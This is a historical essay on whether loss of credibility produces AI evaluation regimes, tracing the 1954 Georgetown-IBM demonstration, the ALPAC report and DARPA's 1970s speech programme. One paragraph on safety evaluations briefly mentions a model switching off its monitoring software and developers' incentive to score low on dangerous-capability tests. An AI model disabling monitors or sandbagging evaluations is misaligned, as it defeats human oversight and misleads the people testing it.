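# Credibility crises as the origin of AI evaluation, from 1960s language research to frontier models

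## The claim that evaluation begins in a loss of credibility

Speech recognition and machine translation are among the oldest branches of artificial intelligence, and they were the first to adopt regular outside testing of AI systems. In *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*, the linguist Mark Liberman (2015) traces this testing to a "crisis of credibility" in both fields. By his account, decades of promises and failures left American funders unwilling to support the work, and funding returned in the mid-1980s only when a manager at DARPA, the US defence research agency, designed a research programme around objective tests.

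Liberman's lecture grew out of a workshop on scientific results that other laboratories could not reproduce. One example was a set of more than 70 promising drugs for Lou Gehrig's disease, none of which had any real effect when researchers tested them again. He argued that language technology had faced the same problem half a century earlier and had found a solution that other sciences could copy.

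Governments and researchers now want tests of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time (OpenAI's GPT-4 was one when it came out in 2023). If they want those tests because they no longer believe what developers say about their own results, the history of speech and translation research is a fair guide to what comes next, but it may be misleading if they have other reasons.

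### Four steps, and what would show each of them

A credibility crisis is a period when the people whose support a field needs stop believing what its researchers say about their results. An evaluation regime is a lasting arrangement in which agreed tests, run or checked by someone other than the developer, affect what the developer is given or allowed to do. Liberman argues that the crisis produces the regime in four steps, each of which should leave its own kind of evidence.

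1. Researchers promise too much. The trace is a recorded promise, made before the results were in and definite enough to fail. One that qualifies is Herbert Simon's forecast of 1957 that a program would be world chess champion within ten years, which Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, cite in their history of AI research. A general mood of optimism does not qualify.
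2. Funders lose faith. Here one looks for a cut, or a threatened cut, with disappointment on record as the reason. Broken promises do not guarantee one. When AI researchers came under attack in the early 1970s for failing to deliver, Koch and Peterson report, DARPA shielded its leading grantees.
3. An outsider imposes an evaluation. The researchers may have a say in the task and the scoring, but somebody else decides that there will be a test, and does so after the loss of faith.
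4. Support returns and depends on the evaluation. Money has to follow the result, whether as a grant to the best scorer or as a programme that its funder renews because the scores improve. A test that runs alongside the funding without touching it would not count.

A field can go through only some of these steps. The ALPAC report of 1966, a committee's assessment of machine translation, was also an outside evaluation, but it ended American support for the work.

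Church and Hestness (2019) make the strongest claim about the last step in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*. They write that Charles Wayne, the DARPA manager in Liberman's story, restarted funding by emphasising evaluation, and that no other sort of programme could have found money at the time, at least in America. Kenneth Church had been a graduate student in the late 1970s and knew the period at first hand. Still, this is a recollection, made more than thirty years later, about what would have happened otherwise. It could be checked by looking for programmes that got money in those years without offering tests.

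The agreement among later accounts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share a witness. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, tell the story in the same order (promises, cuts, DARPA's tests) and cite Liberman for the last part. Koch and Peterson had a detailed history of speech recognition from Liberman himself, though they also interviewed the DARPA and NIST managers who introduced the tests. (NIST is the US standards institute, which ran them.)

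### Why a score might bring funders back

The proposed mechanism starts from a complaint by John Pierce, the Bell Laboratories executive who chaired the ALPAC committee. He wrote in 1969 that speech recognition attracted money by glamour and deceit, and that the work was "an experience, not an experiment". A funder watching a demonstration cannot tell how carefully the builders picked the sentences or how often the recogniser failed the day before. The builders may not know how good it is either. Pierce thought the glamour misled them as much as it misled their funders.

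A benchmark replaces the demonstration with a fixed task, a set of data and a scoring rule, so that anyone can compare systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka use the example of MNIST, in which a system must identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image, and the score is the share of images it gets right. Current methods reach about 99.87%, or 13 mistakes in 10,000 images.

Such a score means little if the system has already seen the answers. Hence held-out test data: examples that the tester keeps from developers until the test, as a teacher keeps back the exam paper after handing out the exercises. For a system *f* and *n* held-out examples, the measured error is an average,

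R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an input (an image, say), yᵢ the right answer, and ℓ a rule that says how much each mistake costs. What a funder wants to know is the error on examples nobody has collected yet. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together make the average a good estimate of it: the test data had no influence on the system, the examples are independent draws from the same source as the future ones, and there are enough of them. An outside tester can go a long way towards arranging all three without understanding how the system works, and without taking its builders' word for anything.

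DARPA's version, the common task method, added two safeguards. A neutral body applied the scoring rule, and participants had to reveal their methods to the sponsor and to one another when the results came out. Liberman argues that funding could start because these safeguards protected the sponsor from being fooled. It could continue because scores made it possible to detect the small steps in which these fields mostly progressed, such as a one per cent improvement that nobody would notice in a demonstration. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the man who led IBM's speech research, adds that such evidence of gradual progress justified stable funding over several decades, even while the field had no product that everyone wanted.

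Liberman records a good reply from sceptics at the time, that you can't turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure. A test can restore faith in a technology only if the technology is improving. Testing was also not the only thing that changed. In their later account of the DARPA programmes, Liberman and Wayne credit ambitious numerical targets and strong multiyear funding together with the common task method, according to the summary published by AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers. Steady funding may therefore explain some of the success attributed to the test.

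The obituary also reports that Jelinek's group at IBM was already comparing algorithms on fixed data with automatic scores before DARPA took up the idea, and that no government funder had told it to. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace many of the same principles to the 1959 doctoral thesis of Bill Highleyman, who worked on handwritten characters and mailed his data to other researchers. A credibility crisis therefore cannot have produced the technique, but it could still explain why a whole field came to work under tests that somebody else ran.

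### Distrust, with or without a failure

In *Trust in Numbers* (2020, first published in 1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that quantitative rigour grows out of political and social pressure and is not inherent in science. A group can rely on its own judgement if outsiders accept it, but a group that outsiders suspect gives up discretion and binds itself to rules that leave less room for favouritism or wishful thinking.

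In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) describes how leading American accountants of the 1920s and 1930s maintained that figures alone often mislead and that the public should rely on professional interpretation. Regulators feared that investors would lose confidence, so they pressed for standard categories. The accountants eventually created their own standards board so that the government would not dictate everything to them.

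The other case is the US Army Corps of Engineers. From 1936, the law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before building it. The detailed methods for calculating those benefits came later, when the Corps was under attack. Electric utilities and railways, which saw public dams and canals as unfair competition, challenged the Corps's figures in Congress. Then the Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, fought for more than a decade over a dam on the Kings River in California, using different methods and getting different answers. Uniform rules seemed the only way to avoid another fight like it.

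The engineers fit only part of the sequence. Distrust did lead to rules, but the pressure came from competitors and opponents. The Corps had not broken any great promise, and it had not lost the faith of its funder, because the congressmen on the relevant committees wanted projects for their districts and seldom asked hard questions. Money was not short either, since the laws of the 1930s brought a huge increase in construction. Porter therefore gives as good a reason to expect formal tests where no credibility crisis has occurred as after one.

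Koch and Peterson apply a related distinction to AI. Organic evaluation is the ordinary way scientists judge results, through peer review, citation and a consensus that forms slowly as researchers adopt a result or ignore it. No central body runs the process, and researchers weigh many qualities at once, including novelty, robustness and cost. Formal evaluation needs a central body, a standard procedure and one or a few measures, and it quickly gives a result that outsiders can understand. Most fields use both. Microbiologists can take years to judge a colleague's theory about a bacterium, but a treatment based on that theory needs a clear result soon. Researchers lose autonomy in exchange for the quick result, because whoever sets the score also decides what counts as progress.

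On their account, AI moved towards formal evaluation partly because its organic evaluation had never worked. The leading researchers belonged to rival schools that could not agree on what made a good theory of intelligence, and outsiders were even less able to judge the work. Koch and Peterson quote a DARPA-commissioned history in which programme managers who lacked the expertise to assess the research judged it by the speaker's nervousness and the faces of the other grantees. A funder's disappointment may have prompted formal tests, but the field also had no way of settling its own arguments, whether or not its funders were satisfied.

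### Four other ways an evaluation regime could begin

The simplest alternative explanation is that evaluation begins with buyers. Someone choosing between two dictation programs wants to know which makes fewer mistakes. If evaluation regimes start this way, tests should appear when several similar products are on sale, customers or people who write for them should choose the tasks, and a good score should bring sales. None of this requires a broken promise or a funding cut. Buyers may also do without formal tests when a product is cheap to try. In *Benchmarking Culture*, the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht (2026) thinks AI has reached this point. He says that AI systems are now consumer products, which people will judge by what they choose to pay for, and that no leaderboard (a public ranking by score) will make that judgment for them.

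A field can also become too large to rely on personal reputation, which works in a small discipline because everyone knows whose results to trust. Porter compares weak and divided disciplines to societies of strangers, in which formal rules replace informal ways of reaching agreement that no longer work. If this explanation is right, testing should increase with the number and variety of researchers and spread during booms, with conference organizers and journal editors asking for it themselves. Some of Liberman's own evidence fits this explanation as well as it fits a crisis. He found that none of the 34 presentations at a 1983 conference on applied language processing used a published data set or a formal measure, while all 274 at the main computational linguistics meeting of 2010 used published data and published evaluation methods. The comparison is rough because these were different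 conferences, but the later one also had eight times as many presentations.

Another possible origin is competition among researchers, who want to beat one another and need a way to compare results. Recht describes machine learning as a field driven by ruthless competition, where a high score on a data set that others agree is hard is an easy way to impress colleagues. If competition is the origin, researchers should build tests without being told to, enter them without being paid, and continue after the funder leaves. Liberman reports similar behaviour. Researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year began testing themselves every hour, and many groups joined the common tasks without funding. He treats this as a consequence of DARPA's regime, and he may well be right. But the behaviour does mean that a regime's survival is weak evidence of how it started. The more relevant evidence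 comes from the first years, before taking part had become worthwhile for its own sake.

The last alternative is fear of harm, which requires distinguishing two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as the standardised tests whose results OpenAI reported when it announced GPT-4. A safety evaluation tests whether a model could cause serious harm, or how it behaves when it has the chance. A tester might ask the model for working instructions for a dangerous virus, or give it a routine job and watch whether it switches off the software that monitors it. Medicine has long had safety tests. Porter notes that statistical methods entered medicine largely through the American government's efforts to control drug companies, because a regulator's personal judgement was hard to tell from arbitrariness in such a contested area.

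Fear and lost credibility can both look like distrust, but they involve doubts about different claims. Pierce doubted that speech recognisers worked. Someone who wants a model tested for its ability to help make a weapon assumes it works, and may doubt the company's assurance that it is safe. So if fear is the origin, demands for testing should increase as the technology succeeds, whereas under the crisis account they should follow disappointment. The result should also determine whether a developer gets permission, as it does under today's release conditions (tests or reports that a developer owes before or after making a model available), rather than whether it gets a research grant. A speech group in DARPA's programme wanted the best result it could get, but a company that faces restrictions if its model turns out to be dangerous has a reason to want a low score on that test, so testers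 have to worry that the system can do more than it shows.

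## Machine translation, 1954 to 1966: an evaluation that ended funding

The promise of machine translation that ALPAC later judged dates from 7 January 1954, when IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. The operator knew no Russian. The New York Times and other papers ran the story on their front pages the next day, and most readers had never heard of a computer doing anything but arithmetic.

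The historian John Hutchins writes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that the program had only six rules and a dictionary of 250 stems and endings. The rules used code numbers in the dictionary. For example, when the program reached the Russian word for "major", that word's code made it look back for a matching code. If it found one on the word for "general", it printed the two words in reverse order, as "major general".

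Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, and his colleague, the linguist Paul Garvin, chose the sentences. IBM spoke of more than sixty, mostly about chemistry. In Hutchins's reconstruction they are much alike: TNT comes from coal, gasoline from crude oil and starch from potatoes, and the same few verbs (prepare, obtain, produce, determine) recur. The builders had made the dictionary and rules for these sentences, so the demonstration could not show how well the system would translate others.

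Dostert admitted that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. But he estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, and he forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" machine translation in important areas of several languages might well be an accomplished fact. The forecast was hedged, but it was a recorded promise with a date and a result, so it could fail. The newspapers went further, and one expected machines to translate all languages with equal ease within a few years.

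### Who paid, and why they asked for advice

Potential sponsors came away from the demonstration believing that good output was a few years off, according to Hutchins's *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation*. Since nobody knew which methods would work, American agencies paid for many projects at once. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) lists the sums up to 1965: $11.9 million from the Department of Defense (including $9.6 million from the Air Force), $6.6 million from the National Science Foundation, and $1.3 million from the CIA, all of it for Georgetown. The first grant to Georgetown on the list dates from June 1956, more than two years after the demonstration.

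These three funders also created ALPAC, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee. They said they wanted technical advice for a joint group they had formed to coordinate their programmes. In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation asked the National Academy of Sciences for a committee on behalf of all three. It first met in April 1964, with John Pierce as chair. In his covering letter, Pierce mentions "strongly held but often conflicting opinions" about the promise of machine translation, which suggests that the funders no longer knew whom to believe, rather than that they had lost faith in the field.

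The spending figures are just as mixed. Air Force support fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, rose to $2 million in 1964 and dropped to $680,000 the year after. The CIA's last listed payment funded Georgetown only to March 1963. But the National Science Foundation's grants, added up by date, total about $650,000 for 1961 and $1.5 million for 1964, and funders don't usually double their grants to a field they have stopped believing in. So the funders' disillusionment, the second step of the sequence, had at most begun when the evaluation started.

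Doubt was more common among researchers. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had organised the field's first conference, argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible in principle. Two of ALPAC's members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it (Hutchins, 1996, *ALPAC*). The others were linguists, a psychologist and a computer scientist. The committee also heard from people still working in the field, including Garvin, by then at Bunker-Ramo, who said he would not advise his company to set up a machine translation service.

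The agencies could justify supporting the research as science, or because it would soon save money or meet a practical need. ALPAC decided early on that most of the support had been given for practical reasons, and it judged the field on that basis.

### Carroll's experiment

The committee needed a way to measure translation quality to judge whether machine translation was good enough, and it found that the government had no reliable one. Pfafflin (1965) had tried reading-comprehension questions. The psychologist John Carroll, a member of ALPAC, objected that this method needs new questions for every text, and that one set may be harder than another. The committee funded his own procedure, which is described briefly in an appendix to ALPAC's report and in full in Carroll (1966), *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*.

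Carroll used six of the existing English translations of a Russian book on cybernetics, *Machine and Thought*. One was a published human translation, supposedly careful, and two were quick human translations, apparently dictated at sight. Three different computer programs produced the other three. He excluded sentences with formulas or tables and any that a translator had skipped, then picked 36 sentences at random from each of four passages, for a total of 144.

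The raters formed two groups of 18. One group consisted of Harvard science students with high verbal test scores and no Russian, and the other of people who read Russian well, including teachers and professional translators. Each rater judged all 144 sentences in random order but saw only one of the six versions of each, so that nobody could use a good version to make sense of a bad one. Three raters from each group therefore judged each version of every sentence. The raters knew that machines had produced some of the translations, but not which ones.

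Raters scored each sentence twice. The first score, for intelligibility, ran from 1 (hopelessly unintelligible) to 9 (reads like ordinary text). Carroll had built the scale by sorting about 200 practice sentences into nine piles that seemed equally far apart and then describing each pile. Raters also timed themselves with a stopwatch as they read and scored.

The second score measured fidelity indirectly. After studying the translation, the rater looked at the original and judged how much information it added. The score was 1 if the original added nothing and 9 if it reversed the meaning, so a low score was good. Raters could give a 0 if the translation contained more information than the original. The students could not read the original, so they compared the translation with an especially careful English version by two Harvard specialists.

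The students' average scores for intelligibility were as follows.

| Translation | Mean intelligibility (1 to 9) |
|---|---|
| Human, published | 8.30 |
| Human, quick (first translator) | 8.21 |
| Human, quick (second translator) | 7.36 |
| Machine, program B | 5.72 |
| Machine, program A | 5.50 |
| Machine, program C | 4.73 |

Both groups of raters scored all three human translations significantly better than all three machine translations on both scales. The machine translations scored near point 5, where a reader gets the general idea "only after considerable study". Their sentences also took about twice as long to read and rate as the human ones. One test sentence was about the degree of automation at which a mechanism can be called an automaton. Program C, which printed alternatives when it could not choose between them, translated part of it as "gives into the present time/period the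 law/right to call the given mechanism", and its term for "automaton" could mean a slot machine. The students took nearly 25 seconds on this version, compared with 7 on the published translation.

The averages hid a good deal of overlap, though, with some machine sentences scoring higher than some human ones. One case shows why Carroll wanted a separate score for fidelity. The original says that by no means every machine is an automaton, but the published human translation says that each machine is far from being called one. The students gave this fluent mistranslation 8.33 for intelligibility, then found that the original added a lot to it (5.67). Program A's version was clumsier but kept the meaning, and the original added little to it (2.00).

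For whole translations, however, the two scores were so closely correlated that Carroll thought intelligibility alone would be enough for most purposes. He calculated that scoring 36 sentences with three raters each would give a translation's average a standard error of about 0.17 points. The smallest gap between a human and a machine translation in his experiment was 1.64 points, nearly ten times as large, so sampling error is not a serious concern for the main result.

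The experiment has other limits. All the sentences came from one book, and raters saw each one in isolation, although a real reader can often work out a bad sentence from the sentences around it. The raters were clever students rather than engineers looking for a fact, and nobody had to use a translation for anything. Carroll said that he had only laid the foundations for a standard test and that others would have to settle how many sentences and raters it needed.

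ALPAC also cited a study closer to real use, in which the American Institutes for Research tested readers on the content of Russian scientific documents translated into English. In physics, readers were 21 per cent slower with unedited machine translation than with human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. The figures for earth sciences were 21 and 25 per cent. Machine translation was clearly worse in both studies, but they differ widely on how much time readers lost, and ALPAC's best-known calculation depends on that number.

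### What cheap translation cost its readers

Unedited machine output was cheap to produce. ALPAC's argument against it was that somebody then had to read it, on a salary. The committee wrote the saving from machine translation, per 1,000 words, as

S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H),

where C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is what an hour of a reader's time costs the employer, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours a reader needs for 1,000 words of machine and human translation.

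For human translation the committee took the price of the Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that farmed work out to thousands of part-time translators. It charged $16 per 1,000 English words, which is $21.60 per 1,000 Russian words, because Russian text grows by about 35 per cent in English. Typing a text into the machine, running the program and printing the result cost $7.63. An analyst's time cost $10 an hour. People read good English at about 200 words a minute, or 0.08 hours per 1,000 words, and the committee doubled this to 0.16 hours for machine output on the strength of Carroll's experiment. Each reader therefore lost 0.08 hours, worth 80 cents, and

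S = 21.60 − 7.63 − 0.80 × N = 13.97 − 0.80 × N.

The saving reaches zero when N = 13.97 / 0.80, or about 17.5 readers. Machine translation saved 37 cents per 1,000 words with 17 readers but lost 43 cents with 18. Hutchins gives the break-even point as 20. One agency told the committee that it made 175 copies of about 90 per cent of its translations. If each copy had one reader, machine translation would have lost about $126 per 1,000 words on those documents.

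Some of the flaws in this estimate favour machine translation. The costs are per 1,000 Russian words but the reading times are per 1,000 English words, and using the same unit for both lowers the break-even point to about 13 readers. The formula also leaves out the cost of misunderstanding. But the doubled reading time is weak evidence for human translation, because Carroll's raters were reading and scoring single sentences, not reading whole reports. Replacing it with the 21 per cent from the comprehension study, and changing nothing else, raises the break-even point to between 65 and 85 readers, depending on whether "21 per cent slower" refers to speed or to time. At 175 readers human translation is still cheaper, though by much less.

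The number of readers is even less reliable, because a copy on a distribution list may go unread. Elsewhere in the same report, the committee complains of translations that nobody reads. It did say that it presented its cost estimates "with diffidence", and it asked for better studies.

Nobody proposed using uncorrected machine translations. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, which had used a translation machine daily since February 1964, employed people to correct its output. The corrected text cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words and took 109 days on average, while the Joint Publications Research Service promised 50 pages in 15 days. ALPAC wrote that the service could do the job for less than half the price. By ALPAC's own conversion, the service would have charged 60 per cent of the price, which was still considerably cheaper.

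The committee also asked 23 translators to translate one passage and correct a machine's version of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute on both tasks. The four fastest translators lost a third of their output when correcting, while the four slowest gained about as much.

The simpler, underlying objection was that the government did not need more translation. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in a normal month. The government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation, so even a perfect machine could not have saved very much, and the government had already spent more than that on the research. ALPAC conceded that it might have taken a different view if the need had been pressing. Machine translation failed partly because of its quality and partly because there was too little demand for it, which better scores would not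 have changed.

### The recommendations and Hutchins's objections

ALPAC recommended spending in two areas. The first was computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, which it said the agencies should support as science and not judge by any foreseeable use in translation. The second was improving translation by any means, for which the committee listed nine items, beginning with "Practical methods for evaluation of translations". Later items included comparisons of the cost and quality of different sources of translation, and of the speed and cost of different machine aids for translators. The committee had been impressed by a German army office where a computer printed a glossary for each text. In the office's own trials, translators without such a glossary took 66 per cent more time on average.

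Some of the Academy's reviewers feared that the report on its own would end support for linguistics as well as machine translation, so Pierce then added a funding figure for linguistics of $2.5 to $3 million a year, spread over four or five centres. The agencies had been spending less than that, an average of about $2 million a year, on machine translation and related work.

Thirty years later, Hutchins accepts that the output was poor and the scepticism justified, but he criticises how the committee made its case. ALPAC printed recent output from four systems beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration and invited readers to notice that the old ones were more readable. Hutchins calls this a major flaw because the 1954 system was built only to handle its own sentences, whereas the later ones faced a general scientific article with no chance to update their dictionaries, and two of the four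 were still experimental prototypes. He is right that the comparison doesn't show whether the field had gone backwards. But ALPAC did tell its readers that the 1954 text was simple or selected, and it concluded that such early results had been "deceptively encouraging". That seems a fair warning about demonstrations, and Pierce soon made the same complaint about speech recognition.

Hutchins also objects that the committee considered only what American government agencies needed, which was English translations of Russian documents. Commerce and industry had other needs, and so did countries whose scientists could not count on reading everything in their own language. This objection is more serious than the first because so much of the verdict rested on the lack of demand. An agency could reasonably ignore other people's needs when setting its own budget, but the public and other scientists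 took the report as a judgment on the technology itself.

The last dispute is over how much the government spent. ALPAC put spending on machine translation and closely related subjects at some $20 million, but Hutchins thinks the real figure for American research on machine translation was nearer $12–13 million. He excludes three conferences, the $59,000 that ALPAC itself cost, a British research group, and $1.36 million for work at the University of Pennsylvania that even contemporaries did not regard as machine translation. These items total less than $1.6 million. Most of the difference comes from his much less certain estimate that perhaps as much as two thirds of the Air Force money went on computer equipment. ALPAC warned that other totals were possible, since each agency had decided for itself what to count. By either estimate, the agencies had spent millions of dollars on systems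 they could not use without human correction.

### How much stopped in 1966

Hutchins's list of projects shows a more gradual decline in American machine translation than the usual account, in which the ALPAC report ended it at once. Hutchins gives a version of that account himself. In one article he writes that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, and Hutchins (2010), in *Machine Translation*, says that it effectively ended most research funding for the next decade.

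Several machine translation projects had closed before the ALPAC committee reported. The University of Washington and the University of Michigan stopped in 1962 and Harvard in 1964. Georgetown, whose system the committee criticised by name, had received no funding since 1963. By then it had working systems at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and at a European nuclear research centre in Italy. The report cannot have caused these closures or Georgetown's loss of funding. Other projects continued after the report, Wayne State University's until 1972 and the University of Texas's until 1975. The Texas group started again in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens.

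ALPAC seems to have kept new projects from replacing those that closed. Projects had been closing since 1962, but at least one funder was still raising its grants. After 1966 the remaining projects wound down and little new government money followed. Hutchins gives no yearly spending after 1965 to compare with ALPAC's figures, so the size of the cut in dollars remains unclear. He is surer that the field's reputation suffered, writing that for years afterwards an interest in machine translation was "something to keep quiet about".

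The translation case therefore supports the first half of Liberman's account better than the second. Researchers made a definite promise and missed it, and their funders grew uncertain enough to call in outsiders, who ran a careful test. But they ran it only once, to help decide whether the work was worth funding, and no developer had the chance to improve a system and have it tested again.

ALPAC already had a tool for regular evaluation. Carroll had designed his scale for repeated use and expected it to show how closely machines were approaching human translators as they improved. It could already distinguish a better program from a worse one. Program C, the weakest of the three, was an early attempt, so the scores also hinted at progress. But ALPAC did not recommend a regular series of evaluations, or tying a research group's next grant to its last score. It recommended testing translations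 that agencies might buy, and supporting research that nobody would judge by its translations. In Koch and Peterson's terms, ALPAC wanted formal evaluation for the product and organic evaluation, by competent linguists, for the science.

American government support for machine translation began to recover only after about two decades, and regular tests of translation systems started with DARPA's programme in the 1990s. In the meantime, researchers remembered evaluation mainly as a danger. At a computational linguistics conference in 1984, under the title "When is the next ALPAC report due?", Margaret King introduced a panel on whether an evaluation could end funding again.

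## Speech recognition, 1969 to 1976: targets set in advance and funding that still stopped

In 1969, three years after ALPAC's report on machine translation, the committee's chairman, John Pierce, published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. The letter was one engineer's opinion of the field, with no committee or experiment like Carroll's to support it. Pierce's employer, Bell Laboratories, had built a machine in 1952 that recognised spoken digits.

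Pierce based his argument in part on the claim that people supply from memory much of what they think they hear. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), a Japanese retrospective that borrows Pierce's title, repeats his example of a noisy train. A native speaker of English can follow a conversation on the train that a fluent foreigner cannot, because the native speaker keeps guessing what the others are saying. Pierce concluded that a machine would need a native speaker's knowledge of English and comparable intelligence to transcribe anything anyone said. Machines could already handle small vocabularies and a few voices, but he saw little use for that.

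His other argument, which lay behind his complaint about experience and experiment, was that people built a recogniser, watched it succeed or fail, and learned nothing the next builder could rely on. In Furui's summary, the field had gained no basic, clear or certain knowledge. Such knowledge was hard to gain. Raj Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* (1977), counted 10 to 15 design decisions in a speech system, each with 3 to 10 feasible options, and estimated that there were between one million and 100 million possible designs. The decisions also affect one another, so nobody can judge one of them alone. A successful demonstration is evidence about a single design. Builders learn little even from a good score unless they can compare it with that of a system that differs in a known way.

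Bell Laboratories stopped its research on speech recognition and resumed it only some years later, when a researcher named Itakura came on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues write in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (2022) that Pierce's letter also hurt funding for speech technology more widely. But two years after it appeared, the field's most important new funder, ARPA (which became DARPA in 1972), started a five-year, $15 million programme called Speech Understanding Research. Wayne Lea recalls in *Contributions of Speech Science to the Technology of Man-Machine Voice Interactions* (1977) that the field was on the defensive after the letter, and calls this programme the first large-scale effort to make computers understand spoken sentences.

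### The targets of 1971

Before the programme began, a study group under Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University worked out what the programme should achieve. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned online history that quotes the group's report, describes two sets of specifications. The first called for a system that handled 10,000 words over the telephone by 1973, and the group concluded that three years was not enough. The second allowed five years for an easier problem, with about 1,000 words, a good microphone in a quiet room, and an artificial grammar that allowed only certain sentences. The group gave this version "a moderate chance of success".

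Speakers would cooperate with the system but talk in connected speech, without the pauses between words that earlier recognisers required. The limit on semantic error, the share of spoken sentences that the system misinterpreted in a way that would make it do the wrong thing, was 10 per cent. If someone says "give me the papers by Newell" and a library system transcribes it as "get me the papers by Newell", the system will still fetch the right papers, so the mistake does not count. Mistaking the author's name for another would count, because the system would fetch the wrong papers. This measure is less strict than word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

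These targets were specific enough that it would be clear if a project missed them. KubeDojo treats them as an answer to Pierce, but that is an inference from the timing. If it is right, something like the sequence of criticism, measurable goals and new funding had already happened once by 1971.

The third step fits badly, though, because no outsider imposed the goals. Two members of the study group that helped to write them then led the work to meet them: Reddy at Carnegie Mellon and William Woods at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), an engineering firm in Massachusetts.

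### What the systems achieved

Carnegie Mellon demonstrated its system Harpy on 8 September 1976. The table compares it with the specification, using figures from Reddy and KubeDojo.

| Condition | Target, 1971 | Harpy, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Many, cooperative | Three men and two women |
| Setting | Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, close-talking microphone |
| Adjustment to each speaker | Slight | 20 to 30 sample sentences |
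| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Task | Constrained, with artificial grammar | Finding documents, with artificial grammar |
| Semantic error | Below 10% | 5% |
| Computing per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | About 28 million instructions |

Harpy's word error rate on this task was 3 per cent. Its builders had combined the vocabulary, pronunciations and grammar in one large network, in which every path was a permitted sentence. The program moved through the network, comparing the recorded sounds with those on each path. At each point it kept the best path and any that matched nearly as well, and dropped the rest. It therefore never had to go back, and one bad match early in a sentence did not necessarily ruin the result.

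Harpy ran about 80 times slower than real time, so in 1976 a five-second question took several minutes to answer. *Speech Recognition*, a 2021 lecture on the history of the technology, qualifies Harpy's success for this reason, since the target was "a few times real time". But the study group had assumed a computer that could carry out 100 million instructions a second. Taking "a few" as three, the target allowed 300 million instructions for each second of speech, which is the figure in the table. Carnegie Mellon's machine carried out only 0.35 million a second, so Harpy used 80 × 0.35 = 28 million instructions for each second of speech. That was about a tenth of its allowance, so it met the target easily.

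None of the other systems did as well. Carnegie Mellon's second system, Hearsay-II, used several programs with different kinds of knowledge, such as sounds or grammar, to propose and check guesses on a shared "blackboard". Reddy says at the start of his paper that its accuracy was similar to Harpy's, but he later gives its semantic error as 16 per cent with the same grammar, three times Harpy's. With a more complex grammar it was 26 per cent. These figures probably understate its error, because the researchers tested Hearsay-II on about 100 utterances from its training data.

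BBN's system, HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), acted as an assistant to a travel budget manager. Users could ask it "How much is left in the speech understanding budget?" BBN's Jared Wolf reported that at the end of the project the system understood about half of its test sentences, spoken by three people, in the workshop proceedings *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (edited by Breaux, Curran and Huff, 1977).

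The remaining team was a collaboration between the System Development Corporation (SDC) and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). SDC lost its computer shortly after the team assembled the system, so the researchers never tested it thoroughly with its acoustic parts. They tested it instead with a simulation of those parts and a vocabulary of just over 300 words. The best version identified 73 per cent of 60 sentences, or 82 per cent when the team ignored mistakes that would not have changed the response. These results give some evidence of how well the system handled grammar and meaning, but they do not show whether it could understand a person talking.

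### Whether Harpy met the goals

Lea wrote in 1977 that Harpy had "substantially met" the goals. Reddy went further and called the programme one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget. Neither was a neutral judge, since Reddy had led the winning team and Lea had worked on the programme at another contractor. Still, they have a good case on the wording of the specification. The study group had asked for an artificial grammar and a constrained task, so Harpy's use of both was within the specification. Their case is weakest on the adjustment to each speaker, because 20 to 30 sample sentences is a lot to call "slight".

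It is hard to tell whether 5 per cent error on this task was better than 50 per cent on BBN's, because each team had chosen its own task and grammar. Vocabulary size is a poor guide to how hard a task is. With a 1,000-word vocabulary, there are 1,000⁵, or a million billion, possible five-word sentences if any word can follow any other, but only 30⁵, or about 24 million, if the grammar allows an average of 30 words at each point. KubeDojo reports that IBM's speech group, which worked outside the programme, later called vocabulary size by itself "practically useless as a measure of difficulty".

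BBN had tried to handle a fairly general part of natural English. Lea thought that such ambitions, at BBN and SDC, had kept the teams from restricting and refining their systems enough to reach 90 per cent. A target that specified an artificial grammar favoured the team that kept most closely to that restriction. It helped a funder find out whether anyone could meet the specification, but was much less useful for finding out which approach would work for ordinary speech. Reddy himself said that Harpy's method needed a lot of memory and would not extend easily to vocabularies above 10,000 words with more complex grammar, though he thought researchers could overcome this.

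Later summaries make the systems' scores look more comparable than they were. *Speech Recognition* lists the final accuracies as 24 per cent for SDC, 44 for BBN, 74 for Hearsay-II and 95 for Harpy. The Hearsay-II figure matches its result with the complex grammar, while Harpy's comes from the simple one. The scores with the simple grammar would be 84 for Hearsay-II and 95 for Harpy. The SDC and BBN scores can't be corrected in this way because those systems never attempted Harpy's task.

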